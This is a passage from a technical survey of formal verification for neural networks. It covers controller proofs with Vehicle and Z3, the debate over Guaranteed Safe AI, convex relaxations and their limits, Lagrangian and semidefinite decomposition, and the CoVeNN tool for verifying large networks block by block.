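The bridge can't always be a condition on the network's output alone. For example, a counter might run from 0 to 3 and then start again, with the network outputting −1 to add one and 1 to reset. The tightest condition on the output a alone is "a is −1 or 1". This permits −1 when the counter is at 3, which would take the counter to 4, so the proof fails although the system is correct. A bridge that works has to connect outputs to states, requiring −1 when the counter is at 0, 1 or 2, and 1 when it is at 3.

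To keep the bridge short, their algorithm adds detail only where the proof needs it. It starts with the whole invariant as one box. A network verifier computes bounds on the output for that box, and the solver Z3 checks whether every output within those bounds keeps the system in the invariant. If not, the algorithm halves the box along each dimension and repeats both steps on each piece.

They tested this on networks that steer an object through a two-dimensional region to a target, and compared it with giving the whole problem to Z3:

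| Neurons in the network | Whole problem | With a bridge | Boxes in the finished bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 32 | 52 seconds | 0.7 seconds | 37 |
| 2 × 56 | 20 minutes | 0.4 seconds | 25 |
| 2 × 64 | over 1 hour | 0.8 seconds | 46 |
| 2 × 1,024 | over 1 hour | 1.9 seconds | 115 |

The largest network has more than a million weights, yet the proof needs only 115 boxes and their output bounds. For one mid-sized network, the algorithm took about two seconds to find that the proposed invariant was wrong.

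These examples suit the method because the system has only two state variables, so each cut replaces a box with four. With ten variables, cutting a box in every dimension would produce 1,024 boxes. Z3 is also a weak baseline because it isn't designed for neural networks. Another tool, NNV, analyzed the largest network over 50 steps in a few seconds, although a proof for 50 steps doesn't cover later steps. Zhou and Tripakis also had to supply the invariants themselves.

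### Joining the two halves in one proof

When one tool proves something about the network and another about the rest of the system, someone has to make sure that both tools use the same condition on the network. In earlier work that combined a network verifier with a theorem prover, researchers did this with pen and paper. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues do it with a language called Vehicle in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026). An engineer writes the condition once, and Vehicle translates it into a training objective, queries for the network verifier Marabou, and a definition for an interactive theorem prover (a program in which a person builds a proof and the computer checks each step).

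If N is the network, ψ the condition on it and Φ the safety property of the whole system, the proof has two parts:

ψ(N), and for every function f, if ψ(f) then Φ(system with f as its controller).

The second part doesn't mention the weights, so it stays valid if an engineer retrains the network.

Their running example is a car on a straight road in a crosswind. At each step the wind changes by at most 1 unit, and the sensor that measures the car's offset from the centre is wrong by at most 0.25. The network receives the latest reading x0 and the previous one x1, and its output is added to the car's sideways velocity. The condition is that the output is within 1.25 of x1 − 2x0 whenever both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25.

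The numbers follow from the safety proof. The expression x1 − 2x0 equals −x0 − (x0 − x1), which cancels both the car's offset and its drift since the last reading. With exact readings, a steady wind and a perfect network, the car would be back at the centre one step later. The change in the wind can move it off centre by at most 1, the two sensor errors by at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75, and the network's own error by less than 1.25, so the car stays less than 3 units from the centre. Its next reading is therefore below 3.25, the condition on the network applies again, and the same argument covers every later step. Automatic tools that follow the network and the vehicle together rarely get beyond a few hundred steps. Daggitt and colleagues proved the result for unlimited time in four provers: Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra.

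The larger example from Daggitt and colleagues is a device that doses the antibiotic vancomycin. A network chooses each dose from the patient's current drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and the concentration must never exceed a critical level. The network must satisfy the condition that the current concentration plus the new dose's own peak stays below that level. The proof also requires the doses to be far enough apart that the earlier ones have already peaked. Their contribution then only falls, while the new dose adds at most its own peak, so the total never exceeds the limit. The Rocq proof takes about 1,200 lines. They describe it as the first proof in a general-purpose theorem prover of safety over unlimited time for a neural controller in a system that changes continuously. To show that the condition can be met, they trained a network with hidden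 layers of 128 and 64 neurons and verified it with Marabou.

The theorem prover does not check Marabou's part of the proof. In Rocq, for example, Vehicle adds ψ(N) as an axiom, so an error in Marabou or Vehicle could make the final theorem false. Marabou can record its reasoning for an independent checker, and Daggitt and colleagues plan to connect such records to the provers. Rounding errors, which make a network on a computer differ from the same network on paper, would still need separate treatment.

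Another weak point is the translation from the engineer's quantities to the network's inputs. Software usually rescales these quantities before the network receives them, and *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) calls the resulting mismatch the embedding gap. For example, a yes/no switch becomes 0 or 1. Verifiers can handle the whole range from 0 to 1 more easily than the two separate values, but then a proof may fail on a value such as 0.005, which the switch can never produce. In Vehicle, the engineer can write the translation into the specification.

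### Cameras and the missing specification

The networks in the crosswind car and the dosing device take a few numerical inputs, each with a known range, but camera images have no such simple description. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that for most data there is no precise mathematical definition of the inputs a network will receive, so researchers usually approximate them by small regions around the training examples. Two photographs of the same taxiway, one in sunshine and one in rain, may differ far more than any such region allows.

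One way to obtain a complete proof is to replace the camera with a second network that generates an image from the vehicle's state. The verifier can then follow the whole loop from state to image to command to the next state. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) uses a generator that produces exactly one image per state, and tests the approach on a simulated braking car and three standard control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) gives the generator additional inputs that vary the image, and the verifier bounds the images for all permitted values of these inputs. The method splits the starting states into cells, looks for failures in each cell by simulation, and then tries to prove the cell safe.

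A proof of this kind covers only the images the generator can produce. Whether these include real photographs still has to be tested, as with the reworded sentences in safeNLP.

Păsăreanu and colleagues avoid the question in the taxiing study because their monitor uses only the network's estimates. The monitor works the same way for any camera image, and it would work for a network far too large for any verifier. Its guarantee still depends on the model of the plane.

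### Does the proof describe the real world?

Every proof in this section includes a model of the network's surroundings, and some researchers doubt that such proofs can ensure safety in practice. The dispute intensified after *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposed a similar structure for AI systems in general. That structure consists of a formal safety specification, a model of the world, and a verifier that produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification relative to that model.

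Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof applies to a system of symbols and not to the physical world. His example is the Perseverance Mars rover, whose engineers used formal verification to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail. They did not prove that the rover would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer. Dickson expects guarantees about AI in the physical world to cover only rough approximations of its behaviour over short periods.

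He also argues that the most serious risks are the hardest to model. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered a single minimal cell for 20 minutes. Even with a proof, someone would have to check that the actual machine matches the one described in the proof.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a related point in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He thinks the three-part scheme moves the problem without solving it, because its advocates must then show that the world model matches reality closely enough. He would rather work out directly what could go wrong. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* treats his talk and Dickson's post as the two most substantive critiques of the approach.

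An advocate of provably safe AI, replying to Dickson's post, accepted most of its specific points but drew a different conclusion. The advocate agreed that the rarity of formal methods is some evidence that they are difficult, but argued that the balance will change as attackers become more powerful and AI systems get better at mathematics. AI systems that are better at mathematics would make proofs easier to find, but that would not by itself supply an accurate model of a patient or a city.

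A better reply is to prove narrower claims. The dosing proof, for example, shows only that the concentration of vancomycin stays below a limit if the body behaves like a single volume of blood with known rates of absorption and elimination. It does not show that the drug will help the patient or that the dose is right. Similarly, engineers can verify that a DNA synthesiser refuses a fixed list of sequences without a model of the human body, though the proof won't cover a dangerous sequence that is missing from the list. Dickson's objection is much weaker against claims like these, because engineers can measure how fast a drug leaves the blood or how a plane responds to its steering, and compare the measurements with the model.

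Some assumptions can also be checked while the system runs. In the crosswind example, the proof depends on the wind never changing by more than 1 unit per step, and a wind gauge could raise an alarm if the wind changes faster than that. But the alarm may come too late to prevent an accident, and it helps only if the system has a safe way to stop.

The taxiing monitor lacks a check of this kind. It reads the network's estimates but takes the plane's motion from the model. If a gust pushed the plane sideways, the monitor would keep calculating from the wrong position and might approve a command that took the plane off the taxiway. A second sensor that measured the true position could correct this. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that some systems may have one, but a system often uses a network because it has no other way to find its position.

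## What is lost when each layer is analysed separately?

Engineers can rarely write interface conditions for hidden neurons by hand, so a verifier has to compute them. Interval bounds take the least computation. They are sound, but they leave out how the neurons vary together, and the block after the cut often depends on those relationships.

### Two neurons that are never on together

A ReLU network can compute an absolute value with two neurons:

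|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, so the output lies between 0 and 1. Suppose also that we cut the network just before the addition, where the two neurons, p and q, each lie between 0 and 1. If the interface condition includes only these ranges, the analysis of the second block must allow for p = q = 1, and the best upper bound it can give on the output is 2.

No input produces p = q = 1, because p = 1 requires x = 1 and q = 1 requires x = −1. For any input, at most one of the two neurons is on. On a graph of p against q, the pairs that occur form an L along the axes, but interval bounds allow the whole square. The condition p + q ≤ 1 would be just as short and would give the right answer, but interval bounds can't express it because it involves both neurons.

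A factor of 2 error in the bounds may do no harm in one layer, but in a deep network these errors compound because each layer's bounds are computed from the previous layer's.

### Twenty rotations

In one example network, each of twenty layers has two neurons and rotates the point (y1, y2) by 45° about the origin, giving ((y1 − y2)/√2, (y1 + y2)/√2). Each layer also adds a bias of 2,000 before the ReLU, and the next layer subtracts it. The bias keeps every ReLU on, so the whole network is linear. The input (x1, x2) is any point with both coordinates between −1 and 1. Twenty rotations of 45° make 900°, or two and a half turns, so the output is (−x1, −x2) and its coordinates also lie between −1 and 1.

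Interval bounds give a very different result, (√2)^20 = 1,024. If both coordinates lie between −r and r, then (y1 − y2)/√2 can be as large as 2r/√2 = √2·r, so the bound grows by a factor of √2 at every layer.

After the first layer, the bounds are still exact for each neuron taken separately. The layer has turned the square into a diamond whose corners lie on the axes, √2 from the origin, so each coordinate does reach √2. But when one coordinate is √2, the other is 0. The box around the diamond also contains points that no input produces, such as (√2, √2), and the second layer's bounds come from these points.

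A verifier that can analyse several layers exactly needs intervals only where it cuts the network. If it cuts once, after layer 9, the first block turns the square by 405°, which is the same as 45°, so the block's exact output is the diamond and the interface condition is the box around it. The other eleven layers turn the box by 495°, the same as 135°. This moves a corner of the box onto an axis at distance 2, so the final bound is 2. If the verifier cuts after layer 10 instead, the first block turns the square by 90° and the output is the same square. The box fits it exactly, and the final bound is 1.

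In this network, a block with an even number of layers loses nothing, and a block with an odd number multiplies the bound by √2:

| Interval interfaces after | Blocks with an odd number of layers | Final bound |
|---|---|---|
| no layer | 0 | 1 |
| layer 10 | 0 | 1 |
| layer 9 | 2 | 2 |
| layers 5, 10 and 15 | 4 | 4 |
| every second layer | 0 | 1 |
| every layer | 20 | 1,024 |

Cutting after every second layer creates nine interfaces and does not loosen the bound, while a single cut in the wrong place doubles it. Fewer cuts are usually safer, but their position matters as much as their number. In this example the right positions follow from the angles, but in a trained network someone has to search for them.

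Analysing wider layers separately can lose more precision. In a layer of 256 neurons whose weights are all 1/16 or −1/16, interval bounds can grow 16-fold. A second such layer can exactly undo the first, so for inputs bounded by 1, the true output bound is 1 but interval analysis gives 256.

The bound also depends on the shape of the condition at each interface. Rotating a point doesn't change its distance from the origin, so if the condition constrained only this distance, the bound would be √2 however many times one cut the network.

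### Interface conditions that record more

The linear bounds from the branch-and-bound example limit each neuron by a linear function of the network's input. For the absolute value they give p ≤ (1 + x)/2 and q ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding these cancels x and gives p + q ≤ 1, which is exact. The bounds are also exact for the rotations, where every ReLU is stable. But they depend on x, so the second block can't be checked using only its own values. It needs x as an extra input, much as the bridge in Zhou and Tripakis's method had to connect the network's output to the state of the system.

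*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) compares the common convex relaxations. A relaxation over-approximates a function such as ReLU with a simpler set of input–output pairs. The popular DeepPoly relaxation bounds each unstable ReLU with one line above and one below. The triangle relaxation uses the same upper line and both natural lower bounds, ReLU(v) ≥ 0 and ReLU(v) ≥ v. It is the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU, but the number of constraints on a neuron can grow exponentially with depth.

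Zonotopes are an intermediate option. A zonotope is the set of all points c + Ey, where c is a fixed centre, E is a fixed matrix and each entry of y ranges from −1 to 1. A box is the special case in which each neuron has its own entry of y. When two neurons share an entry, the zonotope records that their values vary together. A linear layer maps a zonotope exactly to another zonotope, so zonotopes are also exact for the rotations.

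An unstable ReLU adds a new entry to y. If v lies between −1 and 1, then ReLU(v) lies between v/2 and v/2 + 1/2, so one can write it as v/2 + 1/4 + e/4 with e between −1 and 1. For the absolute value this gives

p + q = (x/2 + 1/4 + e1/4) + (−x/2 + 1/4 + e2/4) = 1/2 + (e1 + e2)/4,

which lies between 0 and 1. The zonotope is still not better than the box in every respect, since it allows p = −1/2 (take x = −1 and e1 = −1), and a ReLU never outputs a negative number. Jordan, Dimakis and colleagues (2022), in *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification*, give a way to combine the two.

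Neither linear bounds nor zonotopes are exact for the maximum of two numbers. For inputs between 0 and 1, the maximum network from the branch-and-bound example reduces to x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). The line above the ReLU gives ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1/2, so the output is at most (x1 + x2 + 1)/2. At x1 = x2 = 1 this bound is 1.5, but the true output is 1. The bound misses the constraint ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2, which holds because neither input exceeds 1. This constraint relates the ReLU's output to x2 as well as to its own input, x1 − x2. Multi-neuron relaxations find such constraints by analysing several neurons of a layer together.

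The true maximum is 1 in every column of this table:

| Interface condition | Absolute value | Twenty rotations, cut at every layer | Maximum of two inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| intervals | 2 | 1,024 | 2 |
| zonotopes | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| linear bounds (triangle) | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| multi-neuron constraints | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Richer conditions take more computation. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, consider it too computationally demanding to compute multi-neuron constraints for every neuron, so they do this for only a few, which they choose with the rules that verifiers already use to pick the next ReLU to split. On robustness problems for networks that classify handwritten digits, their version of the verifier Marabou solved 49% more problems than the original and took 17% less time.

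Richer conditions also make the next block harder to check. Suppose the task is to minimise a weighted sum of some neurons and their ReLUs. If the interface is a box, a verifier can handle each neuron separately by trying its two limits and 0. Jordan and colleagues prove that if the interface is a zonotope, the task is equivalent to verifying a two-layer network, which is NP-hard. They compromise by grouping the neurons in pairs and keeping only the dependence within each pair. A two-dimensional zonotope with m entries in y has just 2m corners, which a computer can list in roughly m log m steps.

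### Adjusting the interface to the property

Instead of recording everything about the hidden neurons, a verifier can look for the one fact about them that the property needs. Lagrangian decomposition does this with prices. The verifier makes two copies of the values at the cut, u for the output of the first block and v for the input of the second. It drops the requirement that u = v and charges for differences instead. With a vector of prices ρ, one number per neuron, an upper bound on the output o is

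(largest value of ρ·u over the first block's outputs) + (largest value of o(v) − ρ·v over the interface box).

In any real run of the network, u equals v, so the two multiplier terms cancel and the output can't exceed this sum, whatever the multipliers are. If they are all 0, the sum is the ordinary bound from an interval interface.

In the rotation network with the bad cut after layer 9, the first output is −(v1 + v2)/√2. Suppose both neurons have the same Lagrange multiplier, −t/√2, with t between 0 and 1. The first term is then t, because |u1| + |u2| is at most √2 in the diamond. The second is 2(1 − t), because −(v1 + v2)/√2 reaches 2 in the box. The total, 2 − t, falls from 2 to the exact value, 1, as t rises from 0 to 1, with the cut and box unchanged.

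In the assume-guarantee rule, the best Lagrange multipliers correspond to the interface condition −(u1 + u2)/√2 ≤ 1, a single inequality on a weighted sum of the two neurons. Other properties need other multipliers. Finding the multipliers takes repeated passes through all the blocks, but once they are known, each block can be checked alone.

Bunel, De Palma and colleagues (2020), in *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, cut the network at every layer in this way. They replace each ReLU with its triangle relaxation, solve the small problems for the current Lagrange multipliers, and adjust each multiplier according to how much the two copies differ. Once the multipliers converge, the bound equals that of the undivided triangle relaxation, so the division loses nothing. Stopping earlier gives a looser but still valid bound. The steps resemble running the network forwards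 and backwards, which lets one graphics processor solve several hundred problems at once. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) applies the same idea to branch and bound. Jordan and colleagues replaced the boxes at the cuts with zonotopes and got tighter bounds than the triangle relaxation, in less time, on classifiers of digits and small photographs.

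Semidefinite programming can also be decomposed without extra loss. It uses quadratic inequalities, so it can relate pairs of neurons directly. The verifier must show that one large symmetric matrix, with a row for every neuron, has no positive eigenvalue. Most of the matrix's entries are zero because a neuron interacts directly only with its own layer and the neighbouring ones. *Chordal and factor-width decompositions for scalable semidefinite and polynomial optimization* (2021) represents such a network as a chain of layers.

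Xue, Lindemann and Alur (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for SDP-based Neural Network Verification*, use a theorem about matrices whose non-zero entries form a chordal graph, where every loop of four or more points has an edge joining two points that are not neighbours in the loop. Such a matrix passes the verifier's test, which is semidefiniteness, exactly when it is a sum of smaller matrices that each pass it. For a neural network, each smaller matrix covers two neighbouring layers, the last hidden layer and one row of constants. They prove that the divided problem has a solution if and only if the undivided one does.

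Dividing the problem can greatly reduce the work, which grows at least with the cube of a matrix's size. For a network with twelve hidden layers of 40 neurons, one matrix with 485 rows becomes eleven with at most 121 rows each, which by the cubic rule takes about a sixth of the work. In experiments, the undivided method ran out of memory on this network. But rewriting the undivided problem with a standard software package before solving it often made it more than ten times faster, and it then beat the basic decomposition in nearly all the larger tests. Dividing the problem a second time was still faster on deep networks, but it doesn't help with wide layers, since each piece always contains two whole layers.

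The same splitting works for polynomial constraints of higher degree, as *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) describes. For networks with one layer of ReLUs, *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (2026) proves that a split relaxation is exact under certain conditions, including that no neuron shares inputs with more than one other. In ordinary networks, neurons usually share inputs with far more neurons than that.

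### What the limit theorems rule out

Several theorems show that relaxations must sometimes fail. Each covers a particular kind of interface and leaves others open.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, studied methods that replace each nonlinear function separately with a convex set, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. They proved that the tightest such relaxation gives the same bound as the Lagrangian dual of the original problem for ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and several other functions. For ReLU, no choice of Lagrange multipliers can therefore give a tighter bound than the triangle relaxation when the only other information is a lower and an upper limit for each neuron.

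The theorem doesn't establish how far this ceiling is from the true value, so they measured the gap, using more than 22 years of processor time. The table gives the share of handwritten-digit test images on which a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each is not robust. The search for counterexamples gives a lower limit, and the other columns give upper limits. The exact solver was limited to an hour per problem.

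| Training | Largest change per pixel | Counterexamples found | Exact solver | Best layer-by-layer relaxation | Fast approximation to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.02 | 10.2% | 13.5% | 26.4% | 35.1% |
| on adversarial examples | 0.1 | 16.3% | 34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| with the fast approximation as a training objective | 0.1 | 14.5% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

In the first two rows, solving the relaxation exactly removes only part of the gap. The third row shows that the gap depends heavily on how the network was trained. Salman and colleagues attribute the loss to the box around each layer's values, the build-up of loose bounds from layer to layer, and the slack at each unstable ReLU.

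Their result does not limit branch and bound, semidefinite methods or multi-neuron constraints. It also does not limit some methods that handle one ReLU at a time. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) bounds a single ReLU in terms of all the neurons that feed into it, not only their weighted sum. This gives constraints like ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2. In experiments, a fast algorithm using these constraints beat the best possible result for any method subject to the barrier.

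Interval bounds have stricter limits. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) consider a network whose output should be negative at −2 and 2 and positive at 0. The sign should stay correct under every perturbation smaller than 1, which is half the distance between neighbouring points. The function 1 − |x| meets this requirement. But around 0, interval bounds for |x| double its range, so they prove the sign there only for perturbations below 1/2.

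No other ReLU network solves the problem completely. A network that did would have to output exactly 0 at −1 and at 1, where the sign changes. Mirman and colleagues prove that if a ReLU network has the same output at two points, then there is a smaller interval strictly between them for which interval bounds include that output. Here, the bounds therefore include 0 for some perturbation smaller than 1, so the proof fails.

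Mirman and colleagues offer this as an explanation for the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the best certified accuracy at the time was about 60%, while ordinary accuracy exceeded 95%. The theorem is too narrow to explain a gap this large. Baader and colleagues recount earlier work showing that, for any continuous function on a bounded region and any margin of error, some ReLU network approximates the function and has interval bounds correct to within that margin. So the three-point problem has networks that interval bounds can verify for any perturbation up to 0.99, though they may be very large or training may not find them.

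Networks with a single hidden layer face a stronger limit. Mirman and colleagues show that interval bounds can't verify any such network for perturbations of 0.5 on nine or more points spaced 2 apart with alternating signs. Their proofs assume real numbers, on which a continuous function has to pass through 0 to change sign. A function computed with a computer's rounded numbers can change sign without equalling 0, and *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) uses interval arithmetic to analyse networks built for rounded numbers.

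Baader and colleagues ask which functions have at least one network that a given relaxation bounds exactly on every box of inputs. Among piecewise linear functions of one variable, intervals can do this for all the monotone ones, DeepPoly and the triangle relaxation for the convex ones as well, and multi-neuron relaxations for all of them. With two variables, no finite ReLU network that computes the maximum has exact triangle bounds on every box. Near some point where x1 = x2, every ReLU in such a network either switches exactly on that line or doesn't switch at all. Near that point, a linear function plus a single ReLU can replace the network without loosening the triangle bounds. This smaller network has the error found above, where the triangle bound was 1.5 and the true maximum was 1, so the bounds on the original network can't be exact either.

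The condition "on every box" is necessary. For inputs between 0 and 1, adding a final step that caps the output at 1 makes the triangle relaxation's bound exactly 1. But if both inputs lie between 0 and 0.5, the cap has no effect and the bound is 0.75 instead of 0.5.

Multi-neuron relaxations are exact for the maximum but can be loose for the minimum. Suppose the absolute-value network goes on to compute min(p, q), which a ReLU network can do as p − ReLU(p − q). At least one of p and q is always 0, so the output is always 0. The possible pairs (p, q) form an L, and the smallest convex set containing it is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). This triangle includes the point (1/2, 1/2), where the minimum is 1/2. No convex interface condition at this cut can therefore prove an upper bound below 1/2, or below 500 if the output is multiplied by 1,000, even if the analysis on both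 sides is exact.

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, use the same idea to prove a general result, which they checked in the proof language Lean. For any input region with straight sides and any size of error, there is a ReLU network on which the tightest layer-by-layer convex relaxation is wrong by at least that much, even if it treats all the neurons in a layer jointly. The problem remains if the relaxation jointly treats any fixed share of consecutive layers short of all of them, say 99%, because one can insert layers that only copy their input between the two halves of such a network until no joint step covers both.

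These theorems prove that bad networks exist for every such method, but not that a particular trained network is one of them. Mao and colleagues also prove that, for any ReLU network and input region, there is an equivalent network on that region for which the layer-by-layer relaxation is exact. Their construction adds a final step that clips the output to its true range, which requires knowing that range in advance. Interval bounds would also be exact with this step, so the result is weak evidence for the advantage of multi-neuron constraints. The maximum is better evidence because one small network works for every box.

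The other way around the limit is to divide the inputs into cases. Mao and colleagues show that their relaxation becomes exact if each case stays a convex region with straight sides at every layer. For the absolute value, two cases are enough. If x is at least 0, then q = 0 and p runs from 0 to 1. If x is at most 0, then p = 0 and q runs from 0 to 1. Each case is one arm of the L, where min(p, q) is exactly 0. The number of cases can still grow exponentially, as in any branch and bound. By their count, the worst-case number is never larger than with single-neuron relaxations, and in one example they give, the number is exponentially smaller.

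## Can a trained network be cut into blocks and verified block by block?

The limit theorems don't show how much precision a verifier loses when it cuts an ordinary trained network in only one or two places. Duong, Shriver and colleagues tested this in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) with CoVeNN, which cuts a network into blocks and gives each block to an existing verifier. The interface conditions are interval bounds on the neurons at each cut.

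The purpose was to save memory. The leading verifiers store the network's weights, along with large matrices of coefficients for their linear bounds, in a graphics card's memory. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) gives the example of a single layer with 262,144 neurons and 4,096 inputs, whose weights alone take about 4 GB.

Duong and colleagues tested how large a ResNet the verifiers NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN could handle on a 24 GB GPU. ResNets are image classifiers built from a chain of residual units. Each unit sends its input along two paths, one with two convolutional layers and one with a single layer, and adds the results. Both verifiers could handle a chain of 9 units, but ran out of memory on every problem with 12.

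### Where to cut

CoVeNN chooses the cuts automatically, using four rules:

- Cut only where a layer takes its input, because existing verifiers can handle blocks of that shape.
- Cut where the fewest values cross, which keeps the interface condition short. In a ResNet this favours cuts between residual units, since a cut inside a unit has to cover both paths.
- Prefer later cuts, which make the interface condition more precise.
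- Make each block as large as the verifier can handle, so that there are few blocks.

Large blocks also protect precision, since the verifier loses the relationships between neurons only at the cuts.

### Guessing an interface condition and repairing it

CoVeNN starts with a coarse pass in which the verifier computes bounds on the first block's outputs, CoVeNN uses them as the input range of the second block, and so on to the end of the network. If the bounds on the last block's output prove the property, CoVeNN stops. Otherwise it searches between two boxes for tighter interface conditions.

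The larger box holds the bounds from the coarse pass, which the verifier has proved. To find the smaller one, CoVeNN searches for permitted inputs that make each neuron at the cut as high or as low as possible, using the same gradient calculations as training. Real inputs produce these values, so any valid box must contain them. The true range of each neuron therefore lies somewhere between its sampled range and its proved range. CoVeNN guesses an upper limit of

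sampled limit + F × (proved limit − sampled limit),

where F is a fixed fraction such as 1/3, and does the same for the lower limit. It then asks the verifier to prove the guess.

Duong and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that has two inputs, x1 between −2 and 2 and x2 between −1 and 1. The property is that the output y1 always exceeds the output y2. The cut leaves two neurons at the interface. The coarse pass proves that they stay within ±5 and ±10, which is too loose for the second block. Sampling finds values up to ±2 and ±4, and CoVeNN guesses ±3 and ±5. (These numbers are only illustrative, since with F = 1/3 the formula gives ±3 and ±6.)

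The verifier can't prove the guess, but its failed attempt still yields a bound. For the first neuron, n, it had to show that 3 − n is at least 0 but could only show that 3 − n is at least −1, which proves that n is at most 4. CoVeNN therefore loosens the limit from 3 to 4. It loosens the other limits the same way, which gives ±4 and ±7. The second block satisfies the property under these limits, so the proof is complete.

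| Box for the two neurons | Does the first block guarantee it? | Does the second block reach the property under it? |
|---|---|---|
| ±5, ±10 (coarse pass) | yes | not proved |
| ±2, ±4 (sampled) | no | yes |
| ±3, ±5 (guess) | not proved | yes |
| ±4, ±7 (repaired) | yes | yes |

Duong and colleagues' slides wrongly mark the second block's proof as failing for the sampled box and the guessed box. Both lie inside the box ±4, ±7, for which the proof succeeds.

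CoVeNN uses sampling only to guess conditions. It never relies on a condition that the verifier hasn't proved, so a bad guess wastes time but can't produce a false proof.

In a real network the interface may have thousands of neurons, and tightening all of them would take too long. CoVeNN therefore tightens only the neurons with the widest ranges in each round, and it stops after four rounds or an hour. In the main experiment, it proved the most properties, 95, with 128 neurons per round. It proved 83 with 64 neurons because it tightened too little, and 91 or 92 with 256 because it often ran out of time.

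### What CoVeNN proved

The experiment used four ResNets and three autoencoders, all trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. An autoencoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the image from the list. Duong and colleagues generated 20 robustness properties for each network, 140 in all. The ResNet properties required local robustness, and the autoencoder properties required the reconstruction of a slightly changed image to stay close to the original image.

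The table gives the number of properties proved out of 20. The coarse pass used NeuralSAT.

| Network | Layers | NeuralSAT alone | α,β-CROWN alone | CoVeNN, coarse pass only | CoVeNN with α,β-CROWN | CoVeNN with NeuralSAT | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, base | 20 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 20 | 1 or 2 |
| Autoencoder, wide | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 | 2 |
| Autoencoder, deep | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
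| ResNet, 6 units | 20 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| ResNet, 12 units | 38 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| ResNet, 18 units | 56 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 17 | 18 | 2 |
| ResNet, 36 units | 110 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 3 |
| Total | | 14 | 11 | 45 | 59 | 95 | |

Much of CoVeNN's gain comes from needing less memory. The smallest ResNet fits in GPU memory, so CoVeNN left it whole and proved no more than the verifier did alone. In a separate test with ten properties per network, CoVeNN and NeuralSAT proved the same number on ResNets with 3, 6 and 9 units and differed only on larger networks. The coarse pass added 31 proofs to NeuralSAT's 14, and all 31 were on the three ResNets too large for GPU memory.

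The 110-layer network, with about a million neurons, is the most encouraging case. CoVeNN described the neurons at both cuts only by their ranges, which lose the relationships between neurons, yet it proved 13 of the 20 properties on the coarse pass. The refinement rounds proved none of the other seven.

Refinement added 50 proofs, 41 of them on the autoencoders. An autoencoder has a natural place to cut, its narrow middle layer. Few values cross there, so tightening 128 neurons per round probably covers a large share of them, whereas in a ResNet it covers a small share. Even so, the deep autoencoder ran out of time on 15 of its 20 problems.

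CoVeNN proved fewer autoencoder properties with α,β-CROWN than with NeuralSAT. Duong and colleagues attribute this to the software, since several of α,β-CROWN's optimisations don't support a type of layer that the autoencoders use. They also didn't tune its settings as its developers do for competitions.

According to the abstract, CoVeNN proved nearly seven times as many properties as existing verifiers. That ratio depends on the choice of networks, because Duong and colleagues looked for problems beyond the reach of current tools. A graphics card with more memory would reduce the ratio. Splitting a network's weights across several cards, which *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* investigates, might also reduce it. Ordinary computer memory is not a practical substitute. When Duong and colleagues ran the two verifiers without the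 graphics card, on a machine with 128 GB of memory, the operating system stopped the runs or a single pass took more than 30 minutes.

No tool in the study solved the other 42 problems, and some of those properties may be false. CoVeNN can't show that they are false, because it returns only "proved" or "unknown", and a failure inside one block may not be a real counterexample. Finding a real one requires searching the whole network, which takes much less memory than a proof because the search only runs the network and computes gradients. A verifier could therefore search for counterexamples before cutting the network into blocks. Duong and colleagues plan to use failures at the interface to identify which neurons' ranges need tightening.

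### On/off patterns as interface conditions

CoVeNN chooses which neurons to tighten by the width of their ranges, whether or not the property depends on them. Earlier, in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Gopinath, Converse and colleagues started from the property and looked for patterns of on and off neurons in one layer that guarantee a given output.

Their example network has two inputs, and its first hidden layer computes

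a = ReLU(x1 − x2) and b = ReLU(x1 + x2).

Its second hidden layer computes

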